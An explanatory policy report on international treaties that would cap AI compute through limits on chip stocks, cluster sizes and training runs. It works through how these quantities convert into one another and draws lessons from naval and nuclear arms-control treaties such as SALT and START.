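# Layered limits on AI compute: ceilings on chip stocks, clusters and training runs

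## The three quantities and how they convert into one another

Several groups have drafted international agreements that would slow or halt the development of advanced artificial intelligence by limiting computing power (compute). No such agreement is in force, and the drafts count compute in different units. A ceiling can apply to the number of AI chips a country holds, the size of a group of connected chips, or the amount of arithmetic a developer spends on making one model. Each choice leaves something uncounted, so a party may be able to gain the limited capability through a quantity that the agreement does not limit or gives little weight. This is called substitution, and how much room for it remains depends on how the three quantities convert into one another.

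### Training, post-training and inference

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that determine the output for a given input. Developers find good values for these numbers by training the model. They train a language model by feeding in text, cut into fragments called tokens, and adjusting the parameters step by step so that the network predicts the text better. The first long stretch of training is called pretraining. Post-training then changes the parameters further, through fine-tuning on selected examples and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic's models learned to solve science problems and write code through reinforcement learning.

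Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs without changing its parameters. A chatbot does inference when it answers a question. A model also does inference when it writes practice problems to train the next model, so using one model can be part of building another. Developers call this machine-generated training material synthetic data.

The common measure is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of the kind neural networks perform in enormous numbers. Total computation is measured in FLOP, and speed in operations per second (FLOP/s). Training many large language models takes about six operations per parameter per token. The European Commission's *Training compute of general-purpose AI models* (2025), an annex to its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, gives this rule as C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters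 and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Inference takes roughly two operations per parameter per token because it needs only the forward part of the calculation, but a popular model may process far more tokens in service than in training.

### Why anyone would limit compute

The drafters are worried about capability and use compute as a stand-in for it. According to *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that advocates a halt to the development of superintelligence, this is because nobody knows what a model can do until someone has trained it, and by then it may be too late. But a developer who has chosen a model size and a dataset can calculate the number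 of operations needed before training begins.

The other reason is that chips are physical objects, while data, algorithms and finished models are files that can easily be copied. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that large installations of chips can be detected, their owners can shut users out, and their output can be measured. The chips, known as accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and they depend on few suppliers. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all the leading ones, three firms make most of their high-bandwidth memory, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the most complex machine in the production line. Chips from so few sources can be counted, and the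 five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025.

Compute is a weaker proxy for capability than it used to be. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that training compute was then the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve scrutiny. A year later, in a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), including Heim, still called compute the best available proxy before deployment. But they warned that the correlation between pretraining compute and capability had weakened. Developers were by then getting gains from longer reasoning at inference time and from synthetic data.

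In December 2026 the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. He argued that a regulatory threshold at 10^26 alone could miss capable models, and Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers.

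The capability that a given amount of compute can produce rises over time, although this does not affect how the three quantities convert into one another. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls about threefold a year, and adds that recent data point to a faster fall. At the threefold rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP two years from now would match what takes 9 × 10^26 FLOP today, so a ceiling that is never revised would allow increasingly capable models.

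### A holding, a speed and a total

A chip stock is all the AI chips that a party holds, wherever they are and whatever they run. Because chips differ greatly in speed, most accounts measure a stock in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip released in 2022, instead of simply counting chips. The conversion is a counting rule, an agreed rule for how much each item adds to the total, and there is more than one version. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines one H100-equivalent as 990 trillion FLOP/s in a 16-bit number format, or a score of 15,840, which is the speed in trillions multiplied by the 16 bits. Epoch AI instead compares peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic.

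The choice of number format makes no difference for an H100, because halving the precision roughly doubles the speed. But a hypothetical chip that performs 990 trillion operations per second in either format would count as one H100-equivalent under the treaty draft and half of one under the 8-bit rule. A country with a million of these chips could therefore report a stock of 1,000,000 or 500,000. A stock's capacity for inference also depends on memory and the links between chips, as well as on speed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while 8-bit compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

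A cluster is a set of chips close enough, or connected well enough, to work on one job. Sastry and colleagues use the word for any amount of compute that works as a single system, even when its parts are far apart, though in practice developers concentrate the chips in large data centres because communication over distance reduces efficiency. A ceiling on cluster size limits how many operations per second a party can put behind one job, but not how long the job lasts.

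A training run is a computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, and a ceiling on a run limits its total compute. Definitions differ on where one run ends and the next begins. Scher and colleagues treat post-training as a separate run with a lower limit, whereas the European Commission, for the largest models, adds the stages together and includes the generation of non-public synthetic data. Comparing a published figure with a ceiling therefore requires knowing which definition the figure uses. McCandlish's figure seems to include post-training, since the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification to that effect, but this is weak evidence for such an important number.

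### The identity that links them

One line of multiplication connects the three:

run FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a real workload achieves. It stays below one because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The European Commission gives developers two ways to estimate their training compute, one of which is to multiply total chip time by peak speed and utilisation. Its example is a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours to train on H100s. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

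The total in the example, 370,000 chip-hours, could mean 1,000 chips running for 15 days or 100 chips running for five months. An inspector cannot calculate the size of the cluster from a run's FLOP, or the FLOP from the size of the cluster, until someone reports how long the run lasted and at what utilisation.

Scher and colleagues use the same product to set the threshold below which clusters go unmonitored at 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025. They assume 8-bit arithmetic (FP8) at 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. Each chip has a peak of about 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s and achieves half of that, so the sixteen together manage about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. At that speed, the cluster needs 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft would require monitoring, and two years to reach 10^24, the level it would prohibit. The limit on speed therefore helps enforce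 the limit on totals. A small unmonitored cluster could in principle carry out a prohibited run, but it would have to run without a break for those two years, a length that MIRI calls unprecedented and possibly detectable.

Both times depend on the assumptions used. In 16-bit arithmetic, at the same utilisation, they double. More chips, faster chips or better software would shorten them. The cluster ceiling prevents adding chips and, if it counts in H100-equivalents, switching to faster ones, but it does not prevent software improvements. Software that raises utilisation from 50% to 60% would cut the two years to about twenty months without changing the chip count.

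### A standard case

This section and later ones use a hypothetical case, not taken from any proposal, to compare the ceilings. A party holds 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, the most it is allowed. No cluster may exceed 10,000 H100-equivalents, and no training run may exceed 10^26 FLOP. Each chip achieves 10^15 FLOP/s, about what an H100 delivers in 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation.

The sizes are plausible. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably held fewer than 4 million. The imagined party would have been a substantial holder, but not a dominant one. Stocks also grow quickly. Epoch AI's list of recent findings includes an estimate that the chip company Broadcom alone shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) calculate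 in *How to Catch a GPU* that a cluster of 10,000 draws about 10 megawatts.

| Chips working on one run | Achieved speed (FLOP/s) | Output in a year (FLOP) | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^18 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 (one maximum cluster) | 10^19 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 116 days |
| 100,000 | 10^20 | 3.2 × 10^27 | 12 days |
| 1,000,000 (the whole stock) | 10^21 | 3.2 × 10^28 | 28 hours |

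One maximum cluster needs about 116 days to complete one maximum run. The stock divides into 100 such clusters, so if all of them work all year, the party can complete about 315 maximum runs within the limits. Each run uses about a third of one percent of what the stock can compute in a year. The real number of runs would be lower, because holders use many of their chips to serve customers and some chips always stand idle, but even half as many would be more than 150 a year.

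The bottom row describes a party that violates the cluster ceiling by connecting all the chips it lawfully owns. If it could do this without lowering utilisation, which is doubtful, it would finish a run of 10^26 in a little over a day, compared with 116 days on the lawful cluster. A run of 10^28 would take it 116 days.

### Two ways to layer limits

Negotiators who distrust any single ceiling can add more in two ways. One is to set a sub-ceiling within a total, in the same unit. The party in the standard case might have to keep at least 900,000 of its million H100-equivalents on inference, leaving at most 100,000 for training. Its capacity for maximum runs would then drop from 315 a year to about 31. The party could still shift effort between categories, but every chip added to one would come out of another, so the total would hold. Such a limit requires a dependable way to tell the categories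 apart, which is difficult with chips because the same accelerator can serve customers one day and train a model the next.

The other way is to set parallel ceilings in different units, as the standard case does with its stock, clusters and runs, and as the START treaty of 1991 did with nuclear warheads and the missiles and bombers that carry them. Each ceiling restricts something the others allow. Under the cluster ceiling alone, a party could train one model for a year and reach 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, whereas the run ceiling requires it to stop at day 116. If there were only a run ceiling, the whole stock could be used for one job, which would reach the prohibited level in 28 hours. The cluster ceiling extends that time to months.

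But parallel ceilings have no common total. The identity converts between speed and run size, and two of its terms, time and utilisation, have no limits of their own. The three ceilings also don't restrict what happens between runs. Unless the counting rules prevent it, the party may use the compute of 314 runs for experiments, synthetic data or very long inference, and apply what it gains to the 315th.

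How much separate runs and ordinary inference add to the best single model is an empirical question that multiplication cannot settle. If they add little, a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP on a single training run limits the party to roughly that amount. If they add a great deal, the party's real limit lies somewhere between 10^26 FLOP and the 3.2 × 10^28 FLOP that its stock can perform in a year, a range of more than three hundredfold. The question for anyone designing such an agreement is which combination of ceilings and counting rules leaves the least room for substitution within that range.

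## How START stacked its ceilings, and what earlier treaties had missed

Arms negotiators faced the problem of substitution long before anyone thought of counting chips. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, and the nuclear treaties from 1972 onwards, limited some weapons, and states then built the kinds that the limits did not cover. The START treaty of 1991 was the most thorough attempt to close such gaps. It set several ceilings on the same forces, each counted in different units, and some of them make sense only as responses to problems with the earlier treaties.

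### Warships, 1922 to 1936

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to stop a race in building capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that were then the most powerful weapons at sea. The text, which the British government printed as *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924), limits the total tonnage of these ships, the size of each ship and the caliber of its guns. The United States and the British Empire could each replace their old capital ships with at most 525,000 tons of new ones, Japan with 315,000, and France and Italy with 175,000 each. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun of more than 16 inches. Aircraft carriers had a separate limit on total tonnage. Other warships could be up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches, but the treaty did not limit their total tonnage.

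A navy could therefore have as many cruisers as it could pay for. Pen and Sword's history *Warships After London* describes how navies then competed in submarines and in "treaty cruisers", which were built right up to the limits of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. France and Japan in particular used both to make up for their inferiority in capital ships. The limits were meant to keep cruisers small, but they became the standard size. The treaty also caused a milder shift towards carriers, because it let each party reuse two capital-ship hulls for carriers of up to 33,000 tons. According to a US Navy history, this encouraged governments to convert hulls they would otherwise have scrapped.

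The London treaty of 1930 closed the cruiser gap for the three largest navies by setting separate limits for heavy and light cruisers. The United States could have 18 heavy cruisers, defined as those with guns above 6.1 inches, while Britain could have 15 and Japan 12. Light cruisers, which had smaller guns, were limited by total tonnage, which for the United States was 143,500 tons. The navies then built light cruisers with guns just under the line and hulls as large as those of heavy cruisers. A post on IET EngX, an engineering institution's online forum, describes these ships as similar to heavy cruisers in fighting power too. The tonnage limit still restricted their number, since at 10,000 tons each the United States had room for only 14.

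The London treaty also contained an early form of what later negotiators called freedom to mix, the right of a party to decide how to fill a total. A navy could transfer tonnage between light cruisers and destroyers, up to ten percent of the category that received it. The United States could also give up any of its last three heavy cruisers and build 15,166 tons of light cruisers for each one. Since a heavy cruiser weighed about 10,000 tons, the treaty in effect set an exchange rate of one and a half tons of light cruiser for each ton of heavy cruiser. If a large light cruiser was a match for a heavy one, that rate allowed 50 percent too much light tonnage, and the treaty had no rule for correcting it when ship designs changed.

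*International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the London agreement, exempts all surface warships of up to 600 tons, and those of up to 2,000 tons if they are slow, lightly gunned and without torpedoes. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues sets a floor of 16 H100s for the same reason, to avoid having to inspect everything.

### SALT: counting launchers while warheads multiplied

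The first agreement to limit American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons was the Interim Agreement of May 1972, usually known as SALT I. It counted launchers, meaning silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and submarine tubes for submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). Satellites can photograph silos, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the ceilings as 1,054 ICBM silos and 710 submarine tubes for the United States, and 1,618 and 950 for the Soviet Union. Bombers and warheads had no ceiling. The *SALT I Interim Agreement* forbade converting launchers of light ICBMs into launchers of heavy ones, but it did not stop either country from putting more warheads on each missile.

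Both sides did so with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs). A reentry vehicle is the cone that carries a nuclear warhead down through the atmosphere, and a missile with MIRVs releases several of them towards separate targets. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, reconstructs the Soviet force year by year from the papers of a Soviet official, Vitalii Kataev. In 1973 the force had 1,251 modern ICBMs, none with MIRVs. By 1984 it had 1,398, an increase of only 12 percent, but 778 of them had MIRVs. Multiplying the number of MIRVed missiles of each type by the warheads each carried gives 5,500 warheads on those 778 missiles alone.

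The totals for all strategic weapons also rose. According to the Pentagon's annual reports, American warheads increased from 5,700 in mid-1972 to 9,000 at the start of 1981, and Soviet warheads from 2,500 to 7,000. These figures are probably too low. Norris and Cochran (1997), who reprint them in *US–USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, say their own estimates are higher for both countries throughout the period.

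Both the American and Soviet MIRV programmes were under way before anyone signed the launcher freeze. The first American missiles with MIRVs went on alert in August 1970, and Podvig dates the start of work on the three Soviet types to 1969 and 1970. The freeze therefore did not start either programme, but its ceiling on launchers was no obstacle to them. From the negotiators' point of view, the weapons it allowed were also worse than the ones it stopped. *SALT II*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's official history, explains that one missile with several accurate warheads can destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, which gives an advantage to whoever fires first.

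SALT II, which Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, tried to limit MIRVs by nesting one ceiling inside another. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* sets an overall limit of 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 from the start of 1981. Of these, at most 1,320 could be missile launchers with MIRVs or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. At most 1,200 of the 1,320 could be MIRV launchers, and at most 820 of those could be for land-based missiles. (The three outer ceilings also counted air-launched ballistic missiles, a minor category.) Each party could choose its own mix inside these limits. It could give up land-based MIRVs to put more on submarines, where they were less suited to a first strike, but it could not give up submarine-based MIRVs to put more on land once it had 820 launchers there.

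SALT II still counted launchers. It limited warheads only by setting a maximum per missile, which was the number already flight-tested for existing ICBM types, ten for the one new type each side could introduce, and fourteen for submarine missiles. A force at the ceiling of 820 multiple-warhead land-based missiles would have had 8,200 warheads if each missile carried ten, although neither side had that many ten-warhead missiles. In 1984 the Soviet Union had 778 multiple-warhead land-based missiles carrying 5,500 warheads, which was within the ceiling.

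The US Senate did not ratify the treaty, so it never entered into force, but both governments kept roughly to its limits for some years. Norris and Cochran record that in 1985 the White House retired a missile submarine, the *Sam Rayburn*, to stay within the MIRV ceiling. So the nested limits did affect decisions, even though they were set in the wrong unit.

### What each START ceiling was for

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, in July 1991. The treaty (text in the US State Department's *START Treaty*) gave them seven years to bring their forces below the ceilings in the table. The September 1990 starting figures come from the official American commentary, the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, and follow the treaty's counting rules.

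| START I ceiling | US, 1990 | USSR, 1990 | Substitution it blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 2,246 | 2,500 | Keeping many lightly loaded vehicles that could take more warheads later |
| 6,000 accountable warheads | 10,563 | 10,271 | Putting more warheads on each missile |
| 4,900 of these on ballistic missiles | 8,210 | 9,416 | Moving warheads from bombers to missiles |
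| 1,540 on heavy ICBMs, with at most 154 such missiles | none | 3,080 on 308 | Concentrating warheads on the largest missiles |
| 1,100 on mobile ICBMs | within the limit | within the limit | Moving warheads from silos to launchers that are hard to find |
| 3,600 tonnes of throw-weight | 2,361 | 6,626 | Making up for fewer missiles with bigger ones |

START set parallel ceilings of 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads, which together allowed an average of 3.75 warheads per vehicle. Within the 6,000, it set sub-ceilings of 4,900 warheads on ballistic missiles, 1,540 on heavy missiles and 1,100 on mobile missiles. Without the heavy-missile limit, the Soviet Union could have kept all 308 of its heavy missiles, its most threatening weapons, with their 3,080 warheads, and met every other warhead limit by cutting older and weaker types. Without the 4,900 limit, a party could have put all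 6,000 warheads on missiles that arrive within half an hour. With it, any warheads beyond 4,900 had to go on bombers.

Throw-weight is the mass a missile can send towards its target, including the warheads and the machinery that releases them. American officials had worried about it since SALT I, because Soviet missiles were much larger. The US Department of Defense history records that James Schlesinger, defense secretary in the mid-1970s, thought equal numbers of launchers or warheads were worth little while the Soviet side had so much more lifting power in reserve. A heavy missile that carries few warheads can later be fitted with more, or with larger ones. A throw-weight ceiling limits that potential, whatever the missile currently carries.

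START set the same ceilings for both sides, but they did not constrain them equally. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, points out that only the Soviet Union had heavy ICBMs, and that the limit on mobile missiles in practice applied only to the Soviet Union and then Russia, since the United States chose not to deploy any. The United States was also already more than 1,200 tonnes below the throw-weight ceiling. Its concessions were mainly in the overall cuts. A stack of ceilings is partly a technical design and partly a bargain between parties with different forces, and a sub-ceiling may exist because one side fears what the other already has.

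Some weapons stayed outside START's ceilings. Only a separate political declaration covered nuclear cruise missiles on ships and submarines. The parties agreed to discuss any "new kind" of strategic weapon in a joint commission, but the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text* explicitly states that no party had to delay deployment during those discussions.

### Attribution: how many warheads is a missile?

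START assigned each type of missile an agreed number of warheads, and every deployed missile of that type added that number to the total, however many warheads it actually carried. This rule, called attribution, meant that the total could be calculated by counting deployed missiles of each type, which was easier to do from outside than counting the warheads on each missile. The treaty also forbade testing or deploying a missile with more warheads than the number attributed to its type.

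For types that already existed, the parties simply wrote the numbers down. New types needed a rule, and a weak rule would have invited cheating by design: build a missile that can lift ten warheads, test it with three, and count it as three. START therefore attributed to a new type the largest number of reentry vehicles that it had carried in any flight test. If a missile in a test went through the motions of releasing a vehicle without actually letting one go, that counted too. On top of this there was a minimum for most designs:

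minimum warheads = 40% of throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested, rounded down

The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text* applies the rule to a missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms whose lightest reentry vehicle weighs 100 kilograms. Forty percent of the throw-weight is 440 kilograms, or 4.4 vehicles, so the missile counts as carrying at least four. Modern designs use about half their throw-weight for reentry vehicles, but the Soviet Union insisted on 40 percent because some of its designs were less efficient, so the rule tended to undercount vehicles.

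"Downloading" meant removing warheads from an existing type of missile so that it counted as carrying fewer. This created a risk of breakout, because a party could later put the warheads back. START let each side claim at most 1,250 warheads of such reductions at any one time. If a missile's count fell by more than two, the party had to destroy the platform that held its reentry vehicles and fit a new one. For the American Minuteman III, any reduction required this. Soviet downloading from before the treaty was signed also counted toward the 1,250. The Soviet Union had already cut the SS-N-18, a submarine missile, from seven warheads to three, so each one counted as three warheads but used up four of the 1,250.

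Other rules also gave more weight to what equipment could do than to how it was being used. An empty launcher counted as if it held a missile. If one bomber of a type was equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles, all bombers of that type counted as equipped for them, except those that inspectors could tell apart from the equipped ones.

### The bomber discount

The negotiators deliberately undercounted the warheads on bombers. A bomber takes hours to reach its target, has to get past air defences and can turn back on the way, so it is a poor weapon for a surprise attack, and both sides had an interest in moving warheads onto bombers. Each American bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, though it could carry up to 20, and each Soviet one counted as eight, though it could carry up to 16. These discounts applied to the first 150 such American bombers and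 the first 180 Soviet ones, and each additional bomber counted as the number of warheads it was equipped to carry. Bombers with only gravity bombs or short-range missiles counted as one warhead each, however many they carried.

The official commentary calculates how many missiles this could hide. For the United States, 150 bombers with ten uncounted missiles each make 1,500, and for the Soviet Union, 180 with eight each make 1,440. These totals exclude bombers that counted as only one warhead each. The table shows the whole effect for an invented force exactly at the ceiling of 6,000. In the third row, the load of 16 bombs per bomber is an assumption.

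| Part of the force | Vehicles | Accountable warheads | Actual warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles | 1,000 | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| Bombers with cruise missiles | 100 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Other bombers | 100 | 100 | 1,600 |
| Total | 1,200 | 6,000 | 8,500 |

This force complies fully with the treaty, yet it has about 42 percent more warheads than its accountable total. If bombers are slow and can be recalled, the extra 2,500 warheads are of little use for a surprise attack, and the discount works as the negotiators intended. The discount would become the largest gap in the treaty if someone made bombers as quick as missiles. Any proposal to count inference chips at less than their full speed relies on a similar assumption about what those chips cannot do.

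Both parties reported that they had met START's final ceilings by the December 2001 deadline. No surge in building uncounted weapons followed, unlike the surge in cruiser building after the Washington Naval Treaty. It is hard to say how much credit START deserves for this, because the Soviet Union ceased to exist five months after signing it. Norris and Cochran noted in 1997 that the Soviet collapse and severe budget problems had sharply cut the forces that Russia kept on alert. Because Russia could not afford the forces the treaty allowed, its compliance is weak evidence that such ceilings hold.

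### What New START kept and dropped

START I expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START, which Obama and Medvedev signed in April 2010, was much simpler. It allowed 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not. It dropped the limit on throw-weight and the sub-ceilings on ballistic missile, heavy missile and mobile missile warheads, so each side could mix its forces however it liked within the three totals.

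New START also changed how warheads were counted. For missiles, it replaced attribution with a count of the reentry vehicles actually on board, which inspectors confirmed by choosing a missile and looking. It discounted bombers more steeply than START I had, counting each heavy bomber as one warhead. A B-52 with twenty cruise missiles had counted as ten warheads under START I if it was among the first 150, but now counted as one. Sixty such bombers could carry 1,200 warheads and add only 60 to the total. The justification was that neither side kept its bombers loaded from day to day, so counting the weapons actually on board would have given zero.

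Counting real warheads is more accurate than attribution, but it requires access. New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, though it said it would keep to the numerical limits, and the two sides stopped exchanging the data the count relied on. From then on, neither could check the other's warhead total as the treaty intended. Under START I's rules, a satellite count of silos and submarines would still have given a fair estimate of the accountable total. The parties had used New START's only permitted extension, of up to five years, in 2021, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor.

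### How far the analogy with compute goes

A compute agreement with one ceiling would be open to the same kind of evasion as the Washington treaty or SALT I. START's attribution method would carry over well to chips, because the parties could agree on a number of H100-equivalents for each chip model and then count chips, as START's parties counted missiles, without checking what each chip is doing. START's practice of using the highest performance ever demonstrated would also suit chips, since their makers might otherwise be tempted to quote low figures.

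Warheads and compute become more effective at very different rates, though. Podvig's figures for the Soviet heavy missile show its typical miss distance falling from 700 metres in the 1974 version to 370 in the 1979 version and 220 in the 1988 version, a roughly threefold improvement in fourteen years that no ceiling on warheads prevented. On the estimate that MIRI cites, the compute needed for a given AI capability falls by about the same factor in a single year. Missile accuracy and compute requirements are different kinds of quantity, but the gap in pace is large enough to matter for the design of an agreement. START's final ceilings could stay fixed, whereas Scher and colleagues provide for changing the thresholds after their agreement takes effect.

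Nuclear warheads also have no civilian use, so START never had to separate lawful from unlawful uses of the same object, which a compute agreement must do. The naval treaties are a closer parallel. The Washington Naval Treaty forbade its parties to prepare merchant ships in peacetime for conversion into warships, though they could stiffen the decks to carry guns of up to 6 inches. That rule was workable because a gun mounting is visible, but an observer can't see a chip switch from inference to training.

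The comparison is weakest for the ceiling on training runs. A warhead exists until someone dismantles it, so an inspector who misses it this year may find it next year, and a party that is over the limit can return to compliance by destroying the excess. A training run is an event, and the nearest precedent for limiting one is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which prohibited underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. But after a nuclear test, a state must still use what it learned to build weapons one at a time, out of scarce material. A training run produces a finished model, ready for use on as many chips as its owner has, and since the model is only a file, no inspector can confirm that every copy has been deleted.

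## What the proposed AI agreements limit, and what they leave free

START set numerical limits on missiles, warheads and throw-weight at the same time. In the published proposals for AI, most of the numerical limits apply to training runs, fewer to clusters and almost none to the chips a country may hold. Researchers, advocates and forecasters wrote all of these proposals.

Miotti and Wasil (2023) drafted one of the earliest proposed AI agreements in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. The draft's main provision is a ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of compute. It was only a sketch, and when Wasil posted it online he invited others to describe the compute limits in more detail.

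Miotti and colleagues wrote *A Narrow Path* (2025). Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, wrote *Keep the Future Human* (2025), which argues for blocking artificial general intelligence and superintelligence while developing other kinds of AI. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) proposed a "pause button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues followed in November 2025. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year story in which the United States and China postpone superintelligence until 2040.

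Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds of the four proposals from 2025, and the MIRI figures match those in the treaty draft. The table below adds Plan A and a column for chips. A dash means no threshold is listed.

| Proposal | Run prohibited above (FLOP) | Run monitored or licensed above (FLOP) | Post-training | Cluster prohibited above (FLOP/s) | Cluster monitored or licensed above | Chips held or produced |
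|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | Licence for changes that raise capability | 10^19 | 10^17 FLOP/s | Location registry |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | – | 10^20 | 10^18 FLOP/s | Location registry, production tracking |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | – | – | – | – | Production tracking and cap |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | Prohibited above 10^23 FLOP | – | 16 H100-equivalents | Registry, production tracking, optional production cap |
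| Plan A | Rising ceiling on capability | – | – | – | All AI chips in audited sites | Production growth of at most 4× a year; US cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032 |

### A thousandfold range of run ceilings

The strictest ceiling on training runs, MIRI's 10^24 FLOP, is a thousandth of the loosest, 10^27. MIRI's ceiling was already below the frontier when the draft appeared. Scher and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. About 30 had passed 10^25, according to MIRI's *Summary*, a short version of the draft from May 2026 with the same thresholds. The loosest ceiling is a hundred times that level.

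MIRI's ceiling would therefore halt frontier training immediately. Under Aguirre's ceiling or the one in *A Narrow Path*, developers could continue for a while, unless the licensing authority rejected their applications. But if the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, in a little over six years a training run of 10^24 FLOP will match the capability of a 10^27 FLOP run today.

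Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and because better algorithms will make a training run of 10^24 operations more productive by the time any agreement takes effect. Their proposal also restricts research into more efficient training methods and chips. Without that restriction, they argue, inspectors would have to watch smaller clusters every year, and eventually ordinary consumer computers.

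The draft agreement requires approval as well as monitoring for "monitored" training runs, those above the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP. Before such a run can start, the developer must hand over its code and give inspectors supervised access to its data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. The run may use only techniques from an approved list. The agreement prohibits runs above a higher threshold, but its technical body can authorise exceptions for purposes such as self-driving vehicles or medicine.

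Under the draft, a run's size is the number of operations it performs or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. Training in 8-bit arithmetic therefore doesn't lower the count, and training in 32-bit arithmetic doubles it.

The proposals use different tests to limit post-training. Scher and colleagues prohibit post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, and they class any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. They reason that many such models are already public, and that although nobody can stop people from using them, an agreement might stop large modifications. *A Narrow Path* instead requires a licence for any change that increases a model's capability, regardless of how much compute it uses. That could catch an effective modification that uses little compute, which the FLOP threshold would miss. But someone has to judge, before the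 work is done, whether it will make the model more capable, and that judgment is harder to make and to dispute than a FLOP estimate.

### How long a maximum run would take

Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* each set both a run ceiling and a speed ceiling. Dividing the first by the second gives the shortest time in which a lawful cluster could complete the largest lawful run:

Aguirre: 10^27 FLOP ÷ 10^20 FLOP/s = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

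*A Narrow Path*: 10^27 FLOP ÷ 10^19 FLOP/s = 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years

These times assume the ceilings apply to the speed a cluster achieves. If they apply to peak speed instead, and real workloads reach half of it, both times double. In the standard case each chip achieves 10^15 FLOP/s, so the largest lawful cluster has 100,000 chips under Aguirre's ceiling and 10,000 under the ceiling in *A Narrow Path*.

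The tenfold difference in speed determines which of the two ceilings restricts a developer. In a year, the largest cluster allowed under *A Narrow Path* can perform about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, a third of the run ceiling. The run ceiling would therefore restrict only a developer willing to train one model for more than three years, while its chips aged and competitors found better methods. The speed ceiling would limit everyone else. Aguirre's largest cluster reaches the run ceiling in under four months, so the run ceiling is the main limit there. Raising the run ceiling to 10^28 FLOP would change little in practice under *A Narrow Path*, but in Aguirre's scheme it would allow a run of more than three years on a cluster ten times as fast.

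Both proposals set their licensing thresholds for training runs and clusters a hundred times below their prohibitions, so the ratio between the run and cluster thresholds is the same at both levels. The largest cluster that needs no licence would take 116 days under Aguirre's thresholds, or 3.2 years under those of *A Narrow Path*, to carry out a training run large enough to need one.

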